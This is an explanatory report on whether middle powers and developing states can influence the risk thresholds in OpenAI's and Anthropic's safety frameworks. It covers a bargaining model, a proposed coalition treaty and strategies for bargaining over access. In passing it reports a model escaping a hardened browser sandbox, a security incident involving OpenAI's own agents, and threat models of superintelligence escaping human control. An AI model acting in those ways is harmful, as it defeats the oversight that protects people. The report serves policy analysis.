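# How much leverage middle powers and developing states have over frontier AI developers' risk thresholds

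## Who sets AI risk thresholds and what counts as leverage

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Several publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the steps it promises to take if a model has them. A risk threshold is the level of ability or risk past which the company must take those steps, by adding safeguards, restricting the model or stopping work on it. The European Union imposes its own legal duties on developers of the most capable models, but the companies write these thresholds and decide whether a particular model has reached one.

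Other governments have an interest in where the thresholds lie. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems endangers banks and power grids in countries that had no part in the decision to release it. Those countries' leverage is their ability to change a developer's decision by credibly threatening a loss or offering a gain. They host data centres, supply minerals and chip-making equipment, regulate large markets and train many of the researchers. It is disputed whether these roles let them change the thresholds themselves, or only prices and local conditions of use.

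### How a threshold works

A threshold is the point at which a developer has promised to act. Anthropic has described its original 2023 policy as saying that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, such as biology skills that could help someone make a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same logic to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two levels: High, for abilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent.

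OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It rates a model Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI must have strong security and safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. In the 2025 text, it listed no safeguards for Critical models but wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified some.

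OpenAI uses a good deal of judgement in deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper study before deciding based on all the evidence. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could still occur and how well each safeguard works, and the group recommends for or against release.

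GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI took through this process at the Critical level. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. In a test of 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two previously unknown ones.

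OpenAI released it two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The version for general use refuses 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The strongest cyber features went to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November OpenAI rated a second model Critical and released it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In practice, then, the top level, Critical, sets conditions on release. A government that persuaded OpenAI to call a model Critical earlier would probably gain extra safeguards and some weeks of delay, but would not necessarily keep the model off the market.

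Anthropic's best-known thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, ties CB-1 to weapons that already exist. The corresponding test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. According to the notes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

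Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to build such a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of that specialist to design and deploy the weapon from start to finish.

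Once a model passes CB-1, Anthropic maintains filters that screen requests, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, access controls for trusted users exempt from them, and security against model theft. Past CB-2, it extends protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. Anthropic also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its recommendation for CB-2 is much more demanding than its own plan. It says a developer should make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably take security near level 4 on a scale devised by the RAND think tank. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. An outside government could use the differences between Anthropic's plans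 and its industry recommendations as a fairly precise list of things to ask for.

### Who writes, interprets and revises the thresholds

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI promises to consider them at least once a year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still describes a review by the group, overseen by the board committee.

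At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Outside experts must review a risk report if the Trust asks them to, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits important information. These reviewers can object but have no veto.

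Both companies revise their texts often, and outsiders can find the revisions hard to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the wording changed from helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to replacing world-leading specialists, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. It may have been one, but a model could plausibly meet the older description and not the newer one, and only Anthropic is in a position to apply either. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. When it declared Astra Critical, it linked to the 2025 version, two weeks after promising in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further.

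Governments have no vote in these decisions. The 2025 framework lists the US government "and its partners" among those whose feedback OpenAI takes into account where appropriate. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* adds the European Commission and other government agencies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would like others to make decisions of this weight. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and argued that society should choose the limits. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

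### Which states are outside

An outside state is one that hosts no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion, measured by whether any developer headquartered in the country had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations by 30 July 2026. This threshold comes from the definition of a frontier model in a 2025 Californian law.

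France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but estimates put both companies below the computing-power threshold. Both countries therefore count as outside states for now, though one large training run could change either country's status.

Britain is harder to classify. It hosts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and does frontier work in London, and British law applies to the laboratory's offices and staff. But DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is Californian and subject to American law, and it has the final say over the group's products and money. It makes most sense to treat Britain as an outside state with an asset that no other outside state has, so what works for Britain may not work for Canada or Kenya.

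A middle power here means an outside state with significant influence as a market, supplier, regulator or diplomatic actor, regardless of its wealth. Schwab and colleagues dropped wealth as a criterion because some of the more ambitious rule-making is happening in poorer countries. Among the countries they sampled, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. All outside states share the difficulty Schwab and colleagues describe of governing models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

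### Four things a state can bargain for

The most basic kind of leverage is over price and access, which determine whether a country's people and firms get a model at all, how soon, and at what cost. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers will focus mostly on this, because they control neither the computing power nor the models and may have to trade natural resources or manufacturing capacity for them. Low-income countries have the least to trade. In the case of Astra, a government might press OpenAI to admit the country's national cyber-defence agency to the group with full access. That would be valuable, but it would not change the definition of Critical.

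A state can also bargain over deployment terms, the conditions under which a finished model operates on its territory, such as where the provider stores data or which uses are banned. Most existing AI law outside the United States and China sets terms of this kind. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

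Information and verification are another source of leverage. They include test results, accident reports and access for independent examiners. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four private organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal material such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company linked the agreements to promises it had made in an accord with the White House. An outside state could ask for the same access for its own experts. Such information can embarrass a developer into caution, but an examiner who finds a danger usually has no power to act on it. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given this power to almost none of the evaluation bodies they set up in the sample.

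A change to the threshold itself is the hardest thing for a state to obtain. A state would have obtained one if it caused a developer to lower the level of ability that counts as dangerous, to classify a model as over the threshold when it would otherwise have been judged under it, or to attach stricter duties to crossing the threshold. The state's role has to be shown, since developers change course for many reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped a major part of its training for two weeks, citing a security incident involving its own agents and the early test results on Astra. A government that had been asking for a slowdown that summer could not take the pause as proof of its influence.

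### Where the idea of leverage comes from

Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of economic leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade supplies a country with goods it needs, but Hirschman traced its political influence to its power to stop trading. A trading partner is more exposed when it gains more from the trade, when adjusting to the loss would take longer and hurt more, and when the domestic interests that depend on the trade are stronger. His main example was Germany in the 1930s, whose trade with the small states of south-eastern Europe was a large share of their commerce and a small share of its own.

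Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined this in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by separating sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before anyone has adapted, from vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. Two countries may import the same share of their oil and suffer equally on the first day of an embargo. If one can open its own oil fields at moderate expense, it is much less vulnerable, and the embargo gives the exporter little lasting power over it.

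Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives an example from the chip industry. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Korean firms were sensitive to the cut-off, but Japan's use of its leverage also gave them a reason to become less vulnerable to the next one, and South Korea responded by building up domestic producers.

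Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) they observed that finance and the internet run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others or cut them off. A supply that can be cut off this way is a chokepoint if many depend on it, few control it and nobody can replace it quickly. Liu counts American chip-design software, which Washington has denied to China, and the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines as chokepoints in AI. Under this theory, the advantage lies with whoever has jurisdiction over the most hubs, which for AI is mainly the United States. Outside states control some hubs but depend on many more that others control.

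### A simple bargaining model

These ideas fit into two inequalities. Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's eyes, that a state will carry out its threat, *L* the loss the developer would then suffer, and *C* the cost to the developer of moving its threshold. The developer concedes when

*p* × *L* > *C*

The value of *p* depends on whether the threat is credible. Let *G* be what the state gains by acting, *K* what acting costs it directly, and *R* the retaliation it expects, such as tariffs or withdrawn access. The threat is credible only if

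*G* > *K* + *R*

*G* is what a state gains from carrying out its threat after the developer has refused, such as keeping a dangerous model out of the country and building a reputation for following through. It excludes the benefit of a safer threshold, because by then the state has failed to get one. Governments that count that benefit in *G* will overrate their own threats.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a state threatens to ban a developer from its market for two years unless the developer applies its strictest cyber safeguards one model generation earlier. The ban would cost the developer $900 million, while moving the threshold would cost it $300 million in delay and extra protection. The state would gain $500 million from a ban, but its own firms would lose $200 million and it expects retaliation worth $100 million. The threat is credible because the state's gain exceeds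 these combined losses, and the developer puts the chance of a ban at 50%.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | State's gain against its costs | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 900 | 450 | 300 | 500 against 300 | concedes |
| Developer finds substitutes | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 300 | 500 against 300 | refuses |
| Ban starts in two years | 0.5 | 459 | 230 | 300 | 500 against 300 | refuses |
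| Heavier retaliation | 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 300 | 500 against 600 | refuses |

Substitutes reduce *L*. If the developer can sell customers elsewhere much of the computing capacity that served this country, the ban costs it 500, and the expected loss falls below the cost of conceding. Substitutes can also help the state. If its firms can switch to a rival's model, a ban costs them less and the threat is more credible. But the rival's thresholds may be no stricter, in which case *G* shrinks too.

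Delay weakens a threatened loss because the developer gives less weight to losses further in the future. At the table's assumed discount rate of 40% a year, a loss of 900 that begins in two years weighs about 459 today. Legislators may face a bigger problem than this discounting suggests, because only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning that Astra might be Critical and the model's release, and few parliaments could pass a law in that time.

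Retaliation does not change *L* or *C*, but it makes the state's threat less credible. When the expected punishment rises from 100 to 400, the state would lose more than it gained by acting. The developer can work this out, so *p* falls, here to 0.1, and a potential loss of 900 hardly matters to the developer.

*C* is the least reliable figure. A ban affects the developer's sales in one country, but a threshold normally applies to a model wherever it is sold, so the burden of changing it is worldwide and can be large. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now requires for its strongest models takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors, and describes "great cost and delays" to its research. Much of *C* also comes from the fear of falling behind competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not adopting its own industry-wide standard alone. That part would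 shrink if every leading developer faced the same demand at once. If *C* fell from 300 to 200, the developer would concede in the cases of substitutes and delay, but still not under heavy retaliation. A concession from a single company is also less secure. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to loosen its safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

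*C* also depends on which of the four things a state bargains for. If the same state drops its demand about the threshold and instead asks for early access to the model for its cyber-defence agency, the cost to the developer might be 50. Every figure in the *p* × *L* column is above 50, so the developer agrees in all four cases, even the one where the threat is barely believable.

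## The case that outside states can force thresholds to move

Early access for a cyber-defence agency is useful, but it does little to protect a country if a developer elsewhere loses control of a much more powerful model. Some researchers and campaigners therefore argue that outside states can and should force changes to the thresholds themselves. In the milder version, a state makes market access conditional on safety duties. In the most demanding version, a coalition of outside states would cut economic ties with the United States and China, in stages, until both stopped working towards the most dangerous systems.

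### Why the danger counts as a security problem

The argument is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper by Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, examines what a race to build it would mean for everyone else. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing. A large enough lead would let that country overpower every other state, so each superpower races to stop the other from gaining such a lead first.

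*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that the race will end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world permanently, the losing side attacks while it still can, or the AI escapes human control and causes extinction or something comparable. It describes the first outcome as a change in international relations from anarchy, where no state has authority over the others, to hierarchy. Outside states had no say in starting the race and lose in all three cases, unless the winner happens to treat them well.

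A government can accept much of this without believing that AI will turn on people. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, argues that even if engineers learned to make a superintelligence obey, whoever controlled it could use it to rule everyone else. He also expects governments to seize any private project that came close, so a company's good intentions would not help much.

A state must also decide how likely the catastrophe has to be before it should act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that a 10% chance of extinction is already unacceptable, since nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome,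 such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about a hypothetical technology, so they are weak evidence of how large the danger is, but they are better evidence that many AI researchers would share a government's concern about it.

### Safety duties as the price of market access

In the milder approach, a state uses ordinary law to let foreign developers sell there only if they test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft or meet some other standard before release. If several states adopted the same duties at once, a developer that refused could lose more sales, while one that complied would do most of the safety work only once. The duties could also spread through the Brussels effect, in which companies apply one market's rules elsewhere, or because other governments copy them.

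A state's market rules can affect a developer's risk threshold only if they cover what a model can do, not only how people use it. The developer must also be free to serve that state's market. According to Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. A state has little leverage in threatening to shut out a developer while the developer's own government is already keeping it out of that market.

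Market rules also don't cover models that nobody sells. A developer can use a new model privately to speed up its research, and a government can run one inside a secret military programme. In the race that Amadori and colleagues describe, these models matter most.

### The coalition agreement

Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and their co-authors at ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture designed a treaty to reach such models. They want to push the superpowers into a separate system of verified limits on AI development. As an example of what it could look like, they cite the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

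The MIRI draft would replace developers' judgement with a fixed limit on computing power. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The upper limit is a hundredth of the computing power in California's definition of a frontier model, and some released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, used more than it would allow. To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. A prohibited training run would never begin, so there would be no finished model to assess.

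Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead such an agreement. Amadori, Alfour and their co-authors ask what other countries could do if neither wants to. They first propose trade restrictions by a coalition, whose members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of AI services from them. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for treaties with trade restrictions.

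Import limits press developers to give in by reducing their revenue. Export controls on essential equipment can slow a project even if the developer refuses, because a company cannot train on chips it does not have. This makes the threat of export controls more credible.

The treaty would also set red lines for AI research and tie a countermeasure to each breach, so that a country would know in advance what penalty each step would bring. As it moved on to more dangerous work outside the verification system, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. The pressure on developers is mostly indirect, because the harshest penalties would hit the host country's whole economy, and its government would then have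 to order the developers to stop.

Beyond economic isolation, the treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence against it. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs, but few governments outside the coalition would accept that a training run is one. The paper acknowledges that these measures depart from established custom, and defends them by arguing that AI research, unlike nuclear weapons, may have a single permanent winner.

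They have also been sceptical about force. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, describes nuclear threats against AI projects as "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be vague and there would be no option between inaction and all-out war. The graduated penalties are a sensible answer to the second problem. But a member that had used them all would again have to choose between inaction and war, facing a nuclear-armed superpower that had already endured a total embargo.

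### Activation and timing

Under the proposal, the treaty would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This share is meant to be large enough to put real pressure on a superpower and small enough to reach without one. Rich middle powers could not meet the population condition alone, so the coalition would need some large developing countries.

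Until then, a government could sign without imposing sanctions on anyone, so none would bear the full burden of membership while the group was too weak to achieve anything. Each signature would show other governments that they would not be acting alone. After activation, the authors expect the trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows. They hope the superpowers' rivalry would eventually help the coalition, since either one could badly damage the other's position by joining, and the last country outside would be isolated from the rest of the world.

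They think all this depends on starting early. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough while superintelligence still seems far off. But once a superpower believes it is close to a permanent victory, it may accept enormous temporary losses, and even full isolation might not stop it.

Outside states may also have less leverage by then. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI project by withholding what it needs, but the 2025 paper predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". It adds that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies. Miotti worries that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could let a dangerous project go undetected. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033. If those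 are right, governments would have to negotiate, ratify and activate the treaty within a few years, which is fast for an agreement of this kind.

Alfour thinks a single Western country could once have led this fight alone, but he now considers that hardly conceivable. He also warns that the political will to regulate AI could disappear for good.

### The Vassal's Wager

The obvious alternative for a middle power is to side with one superpower. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes an option in which a country commits fully to that superpower's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Amadori and colleagues call such a bet the Vassal's Wager when the country is counting on its patron to win the race to superintelligence.

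The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rival. The patron must then respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer do anything if it did not. If, purely for illustration, each of these four conditions had a 70% chance once the previous ones had been met, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. The last condition is the hardest to judge from past alliances, because patrons have usually needed something from their allies, such as bases or factories, and a superintelligence might remove that need.

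This is a good argument against treating alliance as the safe choice. It is a weaker argument for the coalition, which also depends on several unlikely things happening, and a member could lose its existing protection if the coalition failed.

Middle powers have other options. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that they build factories, robots and semiconductors to keep their economic weight, and then make sure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that they build advanced AI together, though Amadori and colleagues think they have little chance of doing so competitively. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that they should integrate their industries with American AI development.

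### Defection and the lack of an exit

A superpower could end the penalties by joining the verification system, but the coalition's members would have no comparable way to back out. Their other red lines would lose credibility if they ignored one breach, while imposing the penalties would require some of them to embargo the country that defends them.

The United States could also deal with the coalition's members separately, offering one a tariff exemption or a security guarantee to leave and threatening the rest one at a time. The first to leave would probably get the best terms, and the retaliation would then be shared among fewer countries. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* describes how Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to coordinate against American tariff threats, and blames the structure of the situation more than poor diplomacy.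 Those governments had less reason to hold together, though, because tariffs did not threaten anyone's survival.

When an online critic raised the danger of defection, Amadori acknowledged that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These might keep existing members from leaving, but they would also make a cautious government less willing to join.

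In his better reply, he thinks it would be hard to tempt a country whose leaders expect that, even in the best case, superintelligence would end with the United States effectively dismantling their state, because no trade deal would compensate for that. This reply works for leaders who are convinced, but the plan is demanding, since their conviction would have to survive elections and changes of government in many countries at once.

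### What the argument needs

The case depends on the danger being about as great as its proponents claim. Isolating a superpower economically would ruin many of the countries that did it, so only something like extinction or permanent subjugation could justify it. If AI progress levels off, most of the reasoning about a single winner no longer applies, and the 2025 paper says it cannot offer detailed forecasts for that case. Many governments may never accept the premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that some will see AI as a standard technological race that doesn't require the kind of coordination used against nuclear proliferation. Such a government might still support mandatory testing of foreign models, because the market-access version would be worthwhile even if the danger were much smaller.

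The coalition plan also assumes that the superpowers will not stop on their own, which some researchers dispute. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same beliefs that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing would be self-defeating, because it raises the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest. It finds little scope for a moratorium at present, but some signs that this is changing.

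If Washington and Beijing came to agree, the coalition would have much less to do, and its sanctions might get in the way of a deal. Sanctions would probably not stop them if each were certain it could win. The plan is most likely to work on a government that would like to stop but does not trust its rival to stop too, because the coalition's penalties would give that government some reason to think its rival would have to.

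## The case for bargaining over access and deployment instead

Any government that joined such a coalition would risk losing its access to American AI models. Sceptics think most governments need that access more than they need a say in developers' risk thresholds, and are more likely to get it. The fullest statement of this view is *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wants AI safety campaigners in middle powers to stop trying to steer American and Chinese development and instead help their own countries cope with what it produces.

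### Why pressure from abroad may no longer work

Leicht accepts that foreign rules have changed how American technology companies behave, but thinks they worked best when few politicians were paying attention. In his example, the European Union's data-protection law (the GDPR), mid-level officials negotiated the details, companies built their compliance systems around them, and the law was hard to undo by the time anyone powerful objected.

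Governments now see AI as vital to their economies and security, so they hesitate to leave it to technical officials. The US administration watches for foreign rules that bind American technology companies, and European governments choose their disputes more carefully because they fear retaliation. Leicht doubts that a Democratic president would make much difference, since no administration is likely to invite Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

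He then argues that the US government will not let another country direct AI development in the United States. Defying foreign regulators wins votes at home, and American leaders regard control over AI as a strategic necessity. A foreign safety rule may survive while developers can comply easily, but once it becomes a real burden, they can ask the administration to intervene. He therefore doubts that the EU could enforce its rules where they mattered most. He expects even less from the United Nations, and thinks it would be impossible to persuade the necessary governments to join the ControlAI coalition.

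A shortage of computing power further weakens outside states' leverage. Serving one more customer costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, so it has good reason to accept a large market's rules. But AI models need scarce chips for every request, as Leicht points out in *Cut Off*. A developer that already struggles to serve its American customers therefore loses less when another country shuts it out.

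Finally, this approach can damage the campaigners' credibility. In the United States, opponents accuse safety advocates of importing European rules, and campaigners make that accusation easier when they openly describe treaties and foreign laws as ways to constrain American companies. In their own countries, they are asking governments to use up scarce influence with Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht adds that many campaigners have been reluctant to support European data centres or models because they fear adding another competitor to the race. Ministers who suspect advisers of putting a global cause before the country will be less likely to listen to them on other matters, such as defence against AI-assisted crime.

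Much of this argument is political judgement based on a short record. It is more convincing about Washington than about the developers. It assumes that developers will resist costly rules, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would like industry-wide limits. A company that wants its rivals to meet the same standard might not ask Washington for help against a foreign rule that requires them to.

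### Guaranteed access and protection against misuse

The export controls that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 caused the kind of loss of access that Leicht worries about. Washington imposed them on 12 June 2026, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so nobody could use the models until Washington lifted the controls. The administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, and Leicht thinks it did not seriously consider the effect on allies (*The Moonshot*, 2026).

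His main remedy is to trade data centres for access. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to get about a gigawatt of computing capacity running within one to two years could probably persuade a developer to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If the company broke its promise, the host could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive idle building. If the US government tried to restrict access, the company would have a reason to lobby against the restriction.

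He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. In December 2025, for example, American negotiators brought up food safety standards in talks over a technology deal with Britain, and the deal stalled.

Equal treatment offers limited protection. It would not have helped in June, when Americans also lost access to the models, and it would not cover models that developers release only to selected organisations. Leicht expects that foreign firms will have to meet American security standards to get those models, including standards on their ties to China.

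Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that buys its AI abroad: the supplier may raise prices, divert computing power to customers it values more, or cut the country off. Being able to switch between models deals with price rises, and buying from several providers in different places reduces the risk of losing computing power to other customers. To prepare for a complete cut-off, a country needs secure data centres for its most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model from a dependable ally, which for Europeans could be one of Mistral's.

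Leicht also wants governments to spend more on defence against misuse. He expects AI-assisted crime and terrorism to hit middle powers early, because their people are rich enough to attract criminals and their governments are less prepared. Better cybersecurity and checks on the manufacture of dangerous proteins would protect a country whatever risk thresholds developers set. Most of these defences, unlike guaranteed access, do not depend on a foreign company keeping its promises.

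For the longer term, Leicht wants middle powers to own things that AI makes more valuable. He reasons that AI multiplies what existing industry can produce, so the United States, in a close contest with China, would gain a lot from allies with strong industries. A German or Japanese robot factory could be built around an American model that proposes changes to the production process and learns from the results. The harder such a factory is to reproduce in America, the more its owner can ask for in return. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

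### A frontier model of their own

If Washington keeps restricting its allies, Leicht proposes as a fallback that they build a frontier model together. He estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later.

| Item | Estimated cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
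| Subsidies and payments to limit public opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies for their people and technology | 25 |
| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

He calls the figures guesses that should have roughly the right order of magnitude. He told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to buy and the leading companies would be further ahead. The coalition would still need American chips, and might have to threaten to withhold its own chip-making supplies to keep buying them.

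Leicht does not expect a joint project to happen, since finance ministries would have to borrow enormous sums for something that might fail. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests forming the coalition anyway and using its combined bargaining power to negotiate access. If the coalition fell apart, governments would find out before spending $500 billion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more favourable to a joint project, arguing that no mid-sized economy can catch up alone while the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.

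A successful project would give its members direct influence over one frontier developer's thresholds but no control over those of other developers. As a well-funded new rival, it might also add to the competitive pressure that already discourages stricter safeguards.

### Washington, Beijing or a choice of suppliers

Forethought advises US allies to bargain directly with Washington rather than build their own frontier model. The United States needs their chips, diplomacy and military support to stay ahead of China, so Forethought thinks they should make their help conditional on continued access to frontier models for both their armed forces and their companies. For the threat to be credible, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused. Forethought acknowledges that this proposal is far outside mainstream politics.

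Even a good bargain might not last, because a United States with superintelligence could stop needing its allies. Forethought suggests that the allies eventually demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this unless it is desperate for the chips.

Leicht would rather keep the United States as the main partner, though he accepts that some countries may do well by playing the two powers off against each other. Brookings wants to avoid threats altogether. It thinks using chip supplies to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should be trying to prevent.

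Under the Brookings plan, called "modular sovereignty", Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, and keep control over how they use the results. They would still buy American and Chinese technology, but would have enough alternatives that no single supplier could stop essential services. Governments could support these alternatives through their ordinary purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. For power grids, hospitals and railways, they may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

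Washington may object even to bargaining over access and deployment. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The draft tells governments they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a middle-power project that has nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

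Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes specialising and aligning among the options for middle powers. It advises countries that specialise to concentrate on one or two parts of the AI supply chain, protect them from foreign takeovers, and trade what they make for long-term access to models. It cites Britain's loss of DeepMind to Google in 2014 as a warning.

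A country that aligns with a superpower avoids the cost of developing a specialism, but Chatham House warns that it may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations even where it would prefer its own. This is a serious drawback for a government that cares about risk thresholds, because it may have to give up its own safety rules. A specialised supplier, by contrast, keeps something it can withhold later.

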